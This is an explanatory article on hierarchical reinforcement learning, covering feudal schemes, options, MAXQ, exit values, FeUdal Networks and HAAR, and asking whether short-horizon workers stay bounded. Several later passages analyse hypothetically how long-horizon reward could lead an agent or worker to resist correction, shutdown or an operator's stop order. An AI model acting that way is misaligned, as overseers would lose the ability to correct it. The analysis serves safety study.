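# Hierarchical reinforcement learning: do short-horizon workers stay bounded when trained with a long-horizon manager?

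## How a manager and a worker divide a task

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits control of an agent between policies that work at different time scales. In the usual two-level form, a manager policy picks a subgoal every few steps, and a worker policy chooses the individual actions. The manager learns from the outcome of the whole task, while in many designs the worker learns only from whether it achieved the manager's subgoal. Researchers built these hierarchies to make long tasks learnable, and they often update both levels during the same run, which is called joint training. Performance scores don't settle whether a jointly trained worker keeps its short horizon or comes to pursue the manager's long-run objective.

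"Manager" and "worker" are metaphorical names for functions that turn inputs into choices. Today these functions are usually neural networks. Rewarding a worker means putting a number into the formula that updates it.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a delivery robot in an office building has a state made up of its position and whether it still holds the parcel. Its actions are one-square moves north, south, east and west, and its reward is 1 on the step when it brings the parcel to the right room and 0 on every other step. This reward, which the environment gives for the task as a whole, is called the task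 reward.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of future rewards with each later one multiplied by a further discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ determines how much later rewards count in training. If the robot delivers the parcel on the twentieth step from now, its return is γ¹⁹, which is about 0.14 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.83 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so every move except the last has a return of zero.

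The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. The agent can estimate it by running the task to the end many times and averaging the returns, or by bootstrapping, which moves the estimate for a state towards the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. With γ = 0.9, the square beside the delivery room soon gets a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Each update uses only one reward and one neighbouring estimate, but after enough updates the estimate reflects an event dozens of steps away. A training rule that looks only one step ahead can therefore still make a policy account for distant rewards.

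### Why long tasks are hard, and what splitting them does

Bootstrapping builds estimates on other estimates, so errors accumulate. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated this effect with a toy problem called a combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the end, so the agent has to memorise the whole sequence. They compared a learner that bootstraps from the next state with one that bootstraps from the state 64 steps on. As they lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell faster. Its estimates matched their own training targets about as well as the other learner's did, but they were much further from the true values, and this error grew with distance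 from the end of the lock. Bigger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Even with perfect value estimates, a single policy for a long task has to work out how each step serves a distant goal. For example, the right next step toward the far side of a building depends on the layout of everything in between. A hierarchy splits this problem between two policies. The manager maps the state and the final goal to a subgoal, and the worker maps the state and the subgoal to an action. If the task takes 400 steps and each subgoal holds for 20 (the goal horizon, written c), the manager makes 20 decisions and the worker faces stretches of 20 steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes two further benefits. An agent that commits to a course of action for a while explores more widely than one that decides afresh at every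 step, and it is easier to find out which of a few large decisions caused an outcome than which of hundreds of small ones did.

The gains appear in practice, with limits. Park and colleagues ran four standard methods on four hard simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps per task. None solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the hardest block-moving task. Splitting the policy in two gave plain imitation learning some success on that task. Their own method, which shortens the horizon for both the value estimates and the policy, was the only one to make progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them. In its basic version, the worker only imitates short recorded segments, so the result is good evidence for splitting long problems but hardly any evidence about a worker that learns from reward while its manager is also learning.

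### The feudal scheme of 1993

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes an early and unusually strict version of this division, modelled on a feudal fiefdom. Each level sets tasks for the level below and decides how to reward or punish it. The commands need not mean anything to the lower level at first. It learns to maximise its own reward under the current command, and a command acquires meaning only through its effect on that level's behaviour.

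*Reward hiding* means that a manager rewards the level below for reaching its assigned subgoal, whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. The worker gets the full reward for reaching a subgoal that the manager was wrong to set, and nothing for missing its subgoal, even if it happens to achieve the manager's goal. Dayan and Hinton argued that this lets low levels become competent before the system as a whole has ever succeeded.

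*Information hiding* means that each level observes the world only at the resolution at which it makes choices. The worker does not see the task the manager received, and the level above the manager does not see which subgoals the manager used to carry out that task.

The test task was a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The top level treats the maze as a single region, and each level below splits every region into four. A command is either a compass move to a neighbouring region or an order to search for the goal within the current one. The lowest level has only compass moves. Each level chooses its action based on a state that includes the command from above. All levels learn in the same run, but a level updates its estimates only when the levels below it have followed their commands, so that no manager learns from actions it didn't order.

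The feudal system at first learned more slowly than an ordinary single-level learner, because it wasted many low-level moves on impossible or pointless commands, but it later overtook the single-level learner. When the experimenters moved the goal, the system again started slowly while it unlearned the old location, then searched efficiently because its lower levels already knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton warned that they had barely tuned the learning parameters, so the curves deserve some caution. The skills the lower levels learned are more relevant here than the curves. After training, these levels could efficiently carry out moves that played no part in reaching the current goal, such as going east from one particular quarter of the maze to the next, as one would expect of workers that learned to obey commands rather than to find the goal.

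Dayan and Hinton acknowledged a drawback of the scheme, which is that in some cases a sub-manager that knew the task one level further up "could bypass its manager with advantage". They rejected the idea because a worker that sees everything has to learn over a state space as big as the whole problem. Their remark is about information, whereas reward hiding is about incentive. A worker that can see the larger task but is rewarded only for subgoals has the means to bypass its manager, but training gives it no incentive to do so. Adding the task reward creates that incentive. The 1993 design withholds both the information and the task reward, and much of the field's later work restores one or both.

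### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the other framework that later work draws on, in which sub-policies are called options. An option has three parts: the set of states in which it may start, a policy for acting while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open, at which point an upper policy picks the next option. The definition does not specify what the sub-policy learns from. Sutton and colleagues suggested giving a subgoal value to each state in which the option may end, then training the option to maximise the reward it collects on the way plus that value at the end. They tried this in a grid of rooms, with a value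 of 1 for the target hallway, 0 for the other exits and no other reward, and the learned values approached the correct ones. Inside the room the update bootstraps from the next state, but on the last step it uses the subgoal value instead, so rewards beyond the doorway do not affect what the option learns. This holds only if the subgoal values are local. If a designer set them to the long-run value of the whole task at each exit, the same update rule would train the option on the whole task.

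### Bounded workers and absorption

A *bounded worker* is one whose choices depend on its current subgoal and not on what happens after that subgoal ends. If the worker's state and subgoal stay fixed while something that matters only later changes, such as which room the parcel is for, a bounded worker still chooses the same actions with the same probabilities. A worker has *absorbed the manager's objective* when it pursues the task's long-run return even where this conflicts with its subgoal.

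A bounded worker and one that has absorbed the task objective can behave identically as long as the manager sets good subgoals, but they behave differently when the manager makes a mistake. If the parcel is for a room beyond the south door and the manager sends the robot to the north door, the bounded worker goes north, while the other goes south and delivers the parcel. The second worker gets more task reward, so training that lets this reward reach the worker might favour it. Under reward hiding, that worker gets no reward because it ignored its subgoal.

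However, missed subgoals alone are weak evidence that a worker has absorbed the manager's objective. The worker may still be unskilled, or it may have stopped responding to its subgoals. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), the signal linking a policy to its goal weakens as the horizon grows, and the policy overfits to incidental features of the state. Such a worker stops following its subgoals without adopting the manager's objective. Evidence of absorption has to show that the worker's departures from its subgoals systematically serve the task.

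"Short-horizon" is also ambiguous. It can describe a worker's training signal, its behaviour, or the whole system the worker belongs to, and one of these can have a short horizon while another has a long one.

The worker's training signal is short when the quantities in its update cover only the near future, which an engineer can check in the code. For example, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) note in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that the worker and manager may use different discounts, so that the worker focuses on immediate rewards while the manager focuses on long-term rewards.

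A worker's training horizon does not determine the horizon of its behaviour. Suppose a robot is trained with γ = 0 and gets a small reward for each step that brings it closer to a distant room by the shortest route. It learns to cross the entire building and go around obstacles, even though its training counts only the next reward. Conversely, a sub-policy trained on the full return of a long task may learn only a reflex for opening doors, if opening doors is all it needs to do to maximise that return. The only way to tell whether a worker acts on a long horizon is to change the later part of the task and observe what the worker does.

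A hierarchy of short-horizon parts can pursue distant goals. In the feudal maze, every lower level learned only to satisfy the level above it, but reinforcement works its way through the levels, in Dayan and Hinton's words, "until the whole system satisfies the goal of the highest level manager". A manager that issues a new command every 20 steps can pursue goals as distant as its own return allows, whatever the horizon of the worker that carries out the commands.

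These distinctions matter for AI safety because they affect whether a system has reason to resist correction, such as being shut down, retrained or redirected. Resisting lets a system collect later reward that it would otherwise lose. A component with no stake in anything beyond its current subgoal has less reason to resist, but it still has some, since an interruption would make it lose that subgoal's reward. Klissarov and colleagues see a related advantage in hierarchies that use meaningful skills, because a person can follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" and step in with corrections. But the manager still has a stake in long-run reward, and even a perfectly bounded worker would carry out a subgoal that happened to obstruct a correction. Hierarchical agents are a small and fairly transparent setting for studying these problems. Researchers can specify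 what each level learns from, freeze one level while the other trains, or deliberately give the worker a bad subgoal, and see whether a worker that starts out bounded stays that way.

### What the worker is paid

The worker's reward is the most obvious place to look for trouble, and designers have set it in different ways. Dayan and Hinton mention two versions of a 1992 system by Jameson. In one, the lower level was rewarded for following the upper level's commands; in the other, both levels received the same reward from the world. Both versions learned to balance an upended pole for long periods, so success at the task did not distinguish them. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) reports that worker agents rewarded for achieving a manager's subgoals performed better, and scaled substantially better, than cooperating agents that shared one reward, provided that the manager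 had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. This condition matters because a worker rewarded only for subgoals can be no more useful than the subgoals it gets.

The table groups the designs by how the worker is rewarded. The last column shows the behaviour that the reward alone favours when the manager sets a subgoal that hurts the task. A trained worker may behave differently.

| Worker's pay | Examples | Reward favours, when the subgoal is a mistake |
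|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Option-critic, which trains sub-policies on the task's return; Jameson's shared-reward version | Serving the task |
| Mixture: task return plus α times subgoal return | The feudal networks of Vezhnevets and colleagues | Depends on the weight α and on how much is at stake in the task |
| Subgoal reward only | Dayan and Hinton's feudal scheme; Ahilan and Dayan's worker agents; many goal-conditioned methods, which reward workers for reaching a given state | Obeying the manager |

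## What a worker loses when it values only its own subtask

A worker rewarded only for subgoals can reduce the whole system's reward even when its manager chooses sensible subgoals. There are usually several ways to achieve a subgoal, and the worker takes the one that maximizes its own return. Suppose a robot starts in a room with two doors and must reach a goal outside. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives +10. The manager's only command is "leave the room", and the worker's return counts only rewards received up to the door. The worker therefore takes the nearer door, even if the other door makes the whole trip shorter.

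| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Worker's return | Whole system's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | −4 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

The worker takes the near door and the system gets −2 instead of 3, a loss of 5. More training won't recover the loss, because the worker already solves its own subtask perfectly.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

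The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich named the two standards that differ here. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) sets out a method in which a programmer splits a task into subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a set of available actions, and a pseudo-reward, a form of subgoal reward that scores how desirable each possible end state is. The subtask's worker also collects the environment's ordinary rewards, such as a penalty for each step, while the subtask runs, but none that arrive after it ends.

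A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest return of any policy that the hierarchy permits. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it. In the example, leaving by the near door is recursively optimal and leaving by the far door is hierarchically optimal. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the difference because each of their subtasks had a single end state, in which case the same policy meets both standards.

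MAXQ splits the value of a decision along the same lines. If subtask i calls a smaller subtask or action a in state s, then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward expected while a runs, and C, the completion value, is the reward expected from the end of a to the end of i. V splits the same way at each lower level, down to single moves. In Dietterich's example, a taxi on a small grid must fetch a passenger and deliver them, with a reward of −1 per action and 20 for the delivery. From one starting position the expected total is 10, made up of −1 for the first move north, 0 for the rest of the navigation (the taxi has arrived), −1 for picking up the passenger, and 12 for everything after that. The navigating worker chooses its moves using only the first two numbers, and the 12 is counted only at the top level.

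In the two-door room, the manager's completion value is 0 after the near door (10 minus 10 steps) and 7 after the far door (10 minus 3 steps). So once the manager has experienced both exits, the system has the information needed to avoid the loss. But the worker's choice doesn't depend on these values, and the manager can issue only one command, so it can't act on them either.

Dietterich accepted this loss deliberately, because it allows the savings that make the MAXQ hierarchy worth having. A worker whose values ignore what comes next can use the same policy wherever the goal is, and it can ignore every feature of the world that matters only later. In the taxi task, the navigation worker needs 8,000 stored values if it distinguishes every state and 400 if it ignores the passenger's location and destination. Without such savings, MAXQ needs about 14,000 values in total, compared with 3,000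 for an ordinary learner with no hierarchy. In a bigger navigation task, MAXQ without the savings learned much more slowly than the ordinary learner. With them, it learned roughly three times as fast as the ordinary learner, but its final routes were slightly longer.

Such a worker may also meet the definition of its subtask in a way that doesn't help the whole task. Dietterich rebuilt a maze of hallways and intersections in MAXQ and found that the command to leave a hallway had to specify the far intersection. Without that condition, the learned policy would step backwards into the intersection it had just left, because that is the quickest way to leave a hallway. In another small maze, a natural-looking definition produced one worker that left the left room by entering the right one and another that did the reverse, so the agent moved between the rooms forever. A worker trained on the whole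 task wouldn't have either fault, since going back doesn't help it reach the goal.

### The value of what follows

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aimed for hierarchical optimality while keeping some of these savings. Their language, ALisp, lets a programmer write part of a program and leave gaps for the learner to fill in. Its value decomposition has a third term, which Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006) explain in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*:

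Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

Here ω is the state of the world together with the current place in the program, and u is the choice under consideration. Qr is the reward expected while u runs, and Qc is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, so these two match MAXQ's V and C. Qe, the exit value, covers all the reward that arrives after the subroutine has handed back control. For the worker's first step in the two-door room, the terms are:

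| First step | Qr | Qc | Qe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the near door | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Towards the far door | −1 | −3 | 7 | 3 |

Adding Qe switches the worker to the far door and removes the loss. It also makes the worker's choice depend on the whole future, so the worker is no longer bounded. In the taxi task, the exit value of a navigation move includes the delivery of the current passenger and the fares of all later ones. In the two-door example, if the goal moves so that the near door becomes the better exit, the worker changes doors even though its command is still "leave the room".

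A worker trained with an exit term still does not fully optimize the manager's objective. The surrounding program's code requires it to leave the room, and the long-run return only determines how it leaves. A neural network that receives its subgoal as just another input has no such code constraining it, so the same exit term could lead it to ignore the subgoal altogether.

Marthi and colleagues point out that ignoring the exit value, Qe, risks seriously bad behaviour, but that Qe is hard to learn because it tends to depend on almost every variable in the problem. They found that a worker can often do without most of it. If every choice leads to the same end state, Qe is the same for all of them and can't affect which is best. This is true of a taxi driving to a fixed address, so a bounded worker loses nothing there. Adding a fuel gauge changes this, because the route now affects how much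 fuel is left on arrival. Even then, the worker needs exit values only for things that its own choices affect and that matter later. For example, a taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when choosing a route, because the route doesn't affect share prices.

Marthi and colleagues made the problem harder by adding cliffs to the map, which are squares that bring a large penalty and end the episode if the taxi drives onto them. The subroutine that picks passengers may then have to choose between a passenger on the plains who pays little and one in the mountains who pays more, where an unreliable move could send the taxi over the edge. The right choice depends on how much the taxi would otherwise go on to earn, so the learner can't discard any part of the exit value. This case is also relevant to correction, because going over the cliff ends the episode early, much as a shutdown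 would. The exit term gives the subroutine an incentive to avoid that ending, and the incentive grows with the value of everything still to come.

### How large the loss is

The size of the loss varies widely between tasks. *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) adds a fuel tank to Dietterich's two-room task. The vehicle starts with 5 units of fuel, each move uses one, and moving on an empty tank incurs an extra penalty of 10. It can refuel only in the left room. The recursively optimal worker leaves by the lower door without refuelling, because the penalties fall in the next room, and the system's total reward is −50. The hierarchically optimal policy refuels and leaves by the upper door, for a total reward of 3.

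That task was designed to show the gap, so −50 is not typical. Schultink and colleagues tried a larger taxi task with fuel, which Dietterich had suggested as another case where the two standards differ. They found almost no difference, and none for some starting positions. In the taxi world of Marthi and colleagues, the recursively optimal learner did only slightly worse than the others. It too readily accepted generous passengers going to remote places, because the long drive back fell outside the subtask.

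Schultink and colleagues closed the gap in the two-room task by having the manager give the worker a subsidy that depends on the state in which the worker hands back control. The subsidy equals the manager's value for that state minus its value for the worst end state the worker could reach. In the two-door example, the subsidy is 0 for the near door and 7 for the far one, so the worker compares −2 with −4 + 7 = 3 and takes the far door. They compare this to a contract for a car that doesn't mention colour. A buyer who prefers red can offer extra for it, and the supplier will provide it if the extra exceeds the added cost. They don't prove that the method always reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but it did in the two-room task, even though the learned subsidies were only roughly right.

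A subsidised worker still meets the definition of bounded if the subsidies count as part of the subgoal. Its choices depend on the command and the subsidy for each exit, so if these stay fixed, changing the rest of the task has no effect. But the subsidies come from the manager's long-run values, so moving the goal eventually changes them, which changes the worker's behaviour. Much the same happens in an extension Dietterich proposed, in which the pseudo-reward for each end state moves towards the manager's current value for that state. Both schemes improve the system by passing value estimates between subtasks, and this route also matters for workers with no task reward. The subsidies are at least explicit numbers, which an engineer could read, or set to zero to see what the worker does without them.

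### Naming the door

Giving the manager two commands, "use the near door" and "use the far door", also removes the loss, and the worker needs no information about the goal. For each command, the manager adds the reward from carrying it out to the return available afterwards, which gives −2 + 0 = −2 for the near door and −4 + 7 = 3 for the far one. It chooses the far door, and the system gets a return of 3. The worker's return still ends at the door, and its policy is the same wherever the goal is.

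The original loss of 5 therefore required both a worker that ignored the future and a manager that couldn't specify which exit it wanted. Dietterich suggested defining a few subtasks that are identical except for their pseudo-rewards and letting the learner choose among them. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which also covers hierarchical learning, describes a similar option in which MAXQ designers add relevant state features as subtask parameters to get hierarchical optimality only where they need it.

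Giving the manager a separate command for each end state is realistic when few features of the end state matter. In the two-room fuel task, the subtask of leaving the left room has 72 possible end states, but the vehicle can reach only 12 of them, and a manager could plausibly learn which of 12 commands to give. The number grows quickly as more features matter. If position, remaining fuel and arrival time all matter, and each has ten relevant levels, there are 1,000 combinations. The manager has to learn what each is worth, and the worker has to learn to achieve it. A neural network can share some of that learning between similar commands, but the manager's choice is still much harder than choosing a door.

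Uncertainty causes a different problem. In another example from Marthi and colleagues, a taxi is approaching a fork between a slow, safe road and a fast, riskier one through the mountains. Heavy traffic will trigger a toll, so the fast road is worth the risk only if traffic has risen enough by the time the taxi reaches the fork. The manager can't know this when it gives the order, so no destination or route fixed in advance will always be right. It could wait and give a new command at the fork, or give a conditional command, which means working out the worker's later decisions ahead of time. It could also tell the worker how much a minute saved is worth compared with the risk of a crash, which amounts to passing down exit values again.

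Giving new commands more often keeps the worker bounded, but it leaves the manager with more of the long-horizon problem. In a 400-step task, cutting the goal horizon from 20 steps to 5 raises the manager's decisions from 20 to 80. If the manager sets a subgoal at every step, it makes all 400 decisions, so the worker is as bounded as possible but the hierarchy no longer shortens the manager's problem. Detailed skills run into the same difficulty. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that saves an agent from learning the motor control but fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A manager could get through that door by commanding individual pushes, but it would then have to learn the movements the skill was supposed to spare it.

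A set of commands that are more specific than one vague instruction but less detailed than an order for every step often works, particularly when someone who understands the task can design it. But a manager that is still learning may have suitable commands and not yet have learned when to use them. Until it has, a worker that also values what happens after its subgoal can earn the system more reward than one that doesn't. The simplest way to encourage this is to add some of the task reward to the worker's own reward, which requires neither new commands nor exit values from the manager.

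## Workers that are also paid the task's reward

FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets et al., 2017), which adapts Dayan and Hinton's scheme to deep neural networks, trains its worker on both the task's reward and a reward for following the manager's goal. Most of its tasks are Atari video games, where the task reward comes from the game's points. The worker sees the screen and learns partly from those points, so it has both the information and the incentive to bypass its manager. The reward for following the manager's goal counteracts this, as does a network layout that makes the goal hard to ignore.

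### From goal to action

At each step the manager turns what is on the screen into a latent state s, a list of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. From this and its memory of earlier steps it produces a goal g, a second list of the same length, rescaled so that only its direction counts. A goal therefore specifies which way the latent state should change but not how far. The goal horizon c is 10 steps, but the manager does not wait ten steps between goals. It issues one at every step, and the worker acts on the sum of the recent ones:

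w_t = φ(g_{t−c} + … + g_t)

Here φ is a linear map that compresses the sum into 16 numbers. Because of the summing, each new goal changes the worker's instructions only slightly, and there is no clear point where one subgoal ends and the next begins.

The worker's own network does not receive the goal. It produces a table U with a row of 16 numbers for each possible action. To score an action, the system multiplies its row with w, number by number, and adds up the results. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

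π_t = softmax(U_t w_t)

Linear maps in neural networks usually add a learned constant, called a bias. With a bias, φ could learn to output the same 16 numbers for every goal the manager set, and the worker would become an ordinary single-level agent. Vezhnevets and colleagues left the bias out and argue that the goal therefore always influences the final policy.

The argument is partly right. If φ shrinks every goal to zero, all actions become equally likely, so a worker can't ignore its goals this way and still play well. If the manager reversed all its recent goals, the scores would change sign and the most likely action would become the least likely. But a worker can respond to goals without following them. Suppose w has only two numbers, (1, 0) when the goal is the near door and (0, 1) when it is the far one. If the row of weights for a step towards the far door is (2, 2) and the row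 for a step towards the near door is (0, 0), the far door scores 2 against 0 for either goal, and the worker heads for it with probability 0.88. The architecture allows such weights, so whether the worker learns them depends on its rewards.

### The two returns

The subgoal reward compares where the manager pointed with where the latent state went:

r^I_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

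For each of the last c steps, the formula takes the cosine of the angle between the goal issued then and the change in latent state since. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the latent space were a map and the goal were north, an agent that had moved four squares north and three east would score 0.8, as would one that had moved forty north and thirty east. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to target points because a worker can more reliably shift the state in some direction than reach an arbitrary point. A direction, such as swimming up for air in a submarine game, is also useful in more situations.

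Dayan and Hinton would have given the worker this reward alone. Vezhnevets and colleagues took what they call "a softer approach", in which the worker maximises

R_t + α R^I_t

where R is the task return, R^I is the subgoal return and α is a fixed weight. The update compares this sum with the worker's estimate of it and makes the action it took more likely if the sum came out higher. Since the two returns enter as one number, the update cannot tell where a good result came from. An action that went against the goal and won points gets the same reinforcement as an obedient action worth the same total.

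The manager learns from the task return only:

∇g_t = (R_t − V_t) ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

V is the return the manager expected. If the actual return was higher, the update turns the goal towards the direction the agent moved over the next c steps. If it was lower, the update turns the goal away from that direction. The manager's goals therefore come to point towards good outcomes. They also have a meaning outside the network, which they would lose if the manager instead received gradients (the signals that adjust a network's weights) from the worker's actions.

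The manager's update uses the movement that happened, whether or not the manager ordered it. If the manager orders the north door, but the worker leaves by the south door and the return is higher than expected, the update shifts the goal toward the south. The manager then learns to command what the worker was going to do anyway. Dayan and Hinton guarded against this by letting a level learn only when the levels below had followed its commands. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead assume that the worker's movements will cluster around the commanded direction, because the subgoal reward trains it to follow. Under a particular form of that assumption, they show that the update is a proper policy gradient. The assumption is reasonable when α, the weight on the subgoal reward, is large. When α is small, goals and behaviour may still agree at the end of training, but because the manager adapted to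 the worker rather than because the worker learned to follow.

### When obeying is worth more than the task

In the two-door room, leaving by the near door gives the whole system −2 and leaving by the far door gives it 3. Suppose the manager mistakenly tells the worker to use the near door, and the worker earns a bonus of α for obeying. A worker that counts the whole return gets −2 + α for obeying and 3 for disobeying, so it obeys only if α is more than 5. A worker whose return stops at the door gets −2 + α for obeying and −4 for disobeying, so it obeys for any α of zero or more.

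Discounting gives cases in between. The table uses the same room, and the bonus comes on the step that takes the worker through the door.

| What the worker's return covers | Obeying (near door) | Disobeying (far door) | Worker obeys if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task, no discounting | −2 + α | 3 | α is above 5 |
| The whole task, γ = 0.9 | −4.04 + 0.9α | 0.10 | α is above about 4.6 |
| The whole task, γ = 0.5 | −1.99 + 0.5α | −1.83 | α is above about 0.33 |
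| Only the steps up to the door | −2 + α | −4 | α is zero or more |

This is an illustration, because Vezhnevets and colleagues did not test whether a trained worker would comply with a harmful goal.

The threshold for α is the return the worker would lose by obeying. A fixed α therefore secures obedience when following the manager's mistake would lose the worker little return, and fails when it would lose a lot. This is good for the score, since the worker overrides its manager when that helps most, but bad for correction. Suppose an operator makes the manager order the robot to stop, which ends the task at once. Stopping brings the worker α and carrying on brings 3, so α has to exceed 3. If the prize at the goal were 100 instead of 10, carrying on would bring 93, and α would have to exceed 93. The worker whose return ends at the door stops in both cases for any α of zero or more, because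 walking on only adds step penalties.

The thresholds in the table don't translate directly into the α of FeUdal Networks, which multiplies a subgoal reward that arrives at every step. The Atari experiments clipped each task reward to between −1 and 1, the same range as the subgoal reward. Over ten steps, ignoring discounting, a worker that moves exactly in its goal's direction earns up to 10α more subgoal reward than one that moves at right angles to it. With α = 0.5 that difference is 5, so ignoring the goal for ten steps would have to win at least five extra full-sized task rewards to be worthwhile. Even a modest α could therefore keep the worker following its goals in games where points are rare, but an α below 1 guarantees very little where points are frequent.

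*Montezuma's Revenge* is the extreme case because it rarely gives any reward. Until the agent first reaches a key, the worker's task return is zero, so the worker in effect learns only from the reward for following the manager's goals. FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while a comparable single-level agent needed more than 300 million. The manager learned goals there that marked the ladder and the key, two of the places that other researchers had earlier chosen by hand as subgoals.

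### What the ablations measured

Vezhnevets and colleagues ran several ablations on Atari games, each time removing or replacing one part of the system and retraining it. Two of them directly concern the worker's rewards.

The first variant kept the same network layout, but the worker got no subgoal reward, and the manager learned to set goals from gradients that flowed back from the worker's actions. The whole network therefore trained as one piece on the task reward, and a goal was only an internal signal. This variant scored well below the full system, as did a version whose manager learned through a more conventional policy gradient and another whose goals were target points instead of directions.

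In the second, the worker learned from the subgoal reward alone, as in the 1993 scheme. This purely feudal version performed better than those three variants but worse than the full system. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that letting the worker experience the task reward helps.

The mixture scored best, and several explanations would fit that result. The worker may have learned to override bad goals, which would mean it had absorbed the manager's objective. It may also have used the points to choose among different ways of following a good goal, just as a worker with an exit value chooses the better door when the command is only "leave the room". A direction in latent space leaves many such choices open, such as whether to shoot while moving. The points may also have helped early in training, when the manager's goals were still close to random and following them taught the worker little.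 All three would produce similar learning curves, so the ablation can't distinguish them.

The curves also show only what each design can reach after a good deal of tuning. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 100 agents with randomly drawn settings and plotted the average of the five with the highest final scores. For FeUdal Networks, the settings included α, the weight on obedience, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the five best agents on a game may have had quite different values of α.

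A separate experiment varied α between 0 and 1, with the learning rate and one other setting fixed, and recorded each agent's score after 200 million steps. Agents with a high α clearly scored better on *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but on other games the best value could be lower than 1. So on some games scoring and attending to the manager did not visibly conflict, while on others agents did better when the points counted for relatively more. Since the range stopped at 1, the best α for *Gravitar* and *Amidar* may be higher. The plots show only scores, so a low-α agent that scored well may have been ignoring its manager or following one whose goals had come to match its own habits.

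Later work has not settled how to balance the two rewards. Klissarov and colleagues write that no one has yet thoroughly examined how hierarchical agents combine them. They mention a 2022 proposal by Zahavy and co-authors to treat the balance as constrained optimisation, in which training adjusts the weight on one reward so that the other stays within a limit. This could be applied to obedience by requiring the worker to follow, say, 95% of its subgoals and raising α until it did. In the two-door room, α would climb past 5. But the constraint would hold only for the subgoals met in training. Obeying an operator's order to stop, issued for the first time after training, could lose the worker far more task reward than obeying any of those subgoals did.

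### Paying the worker the manager's advantage

The mixture needs someone to define a subgoal reward, which in turn needs a sensible measure of distance or direction between states. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, got rid of that requirement with a method called HAAR. Its manager picks one of six skills, and the worker runs the chosen skill for k steps. The worker's reward comes from the manager's advantage, which measures how much better those k steps turned out than the manager expected:

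A = r^h + γ_h V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

Here r^h is the task reward collected during the k steps, V is the manager's value estimate and γ_h is the manager's discount. The worker receives A/k at each of the k steps instead of the environment's reward.

In the two-door room, suppose the command is "leave the room" and the worker has used each door half the time, so the manager values the starting position at 0.5. Leaving by the near door gives an advantage of −2 + 0 − 0.5 = −2.5, and leaving by the far door gives −4 + 7 − 0.5 = 2.5. The difference is 5, the same as the difference in the whole system's return. The worker's reward already includes the value of what happens beyond the door, so cutting off the worker's return at the door would not remove it. The advantages would be the same if the manager named the near door, because HAAR has no counterpart of α and doesn't reward obedience itself.

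Li and colleagues prove that a worker trained this way improves the task's return. The main step is to sum the advantages over a whole episode, without discounting. Each advantage adds the value at the end of its stretch and subtracts the value at the start, so all the value terms cancel except the value of the episode's starting state. The sum is therefore the total task reward minus that starting value. Since the new worker's behaviour doesn't affect the starting value, maximising the summed advantages also maximises the task return.

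The full proof requires that each level's training method improve that level's own objective at every update, that the discounts be close to 1 with k not too large, and that one level stay fixed while the other learns. Li and colleagues updated both levels from the same batch of experience, so the last condition did not hold. On one task, updating both levels together reached the same final success rate as strict alternation in about half the time.

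Mathematically, the HAAR worker optimises the manager's long-run objective, but it is still bounded by what it can observe. In the experiments, a simulated four-legged ant or a swimmer had to cross a maze. The manager perceived the walls and the goal through a range sensor, while the worker received only the state of its own body, chiefly its joint angles, and the label of the current skill. Given the same body state and label, the worker chooses its actions with the same probabilities wherever the goal is. HAAR therefore keeps information hiding even though it drops reward hiding. Li and colleagues restricted the worker's inputs partly so that the skills would transfer to other mazes and partly to keep the system from using one skill for everything.

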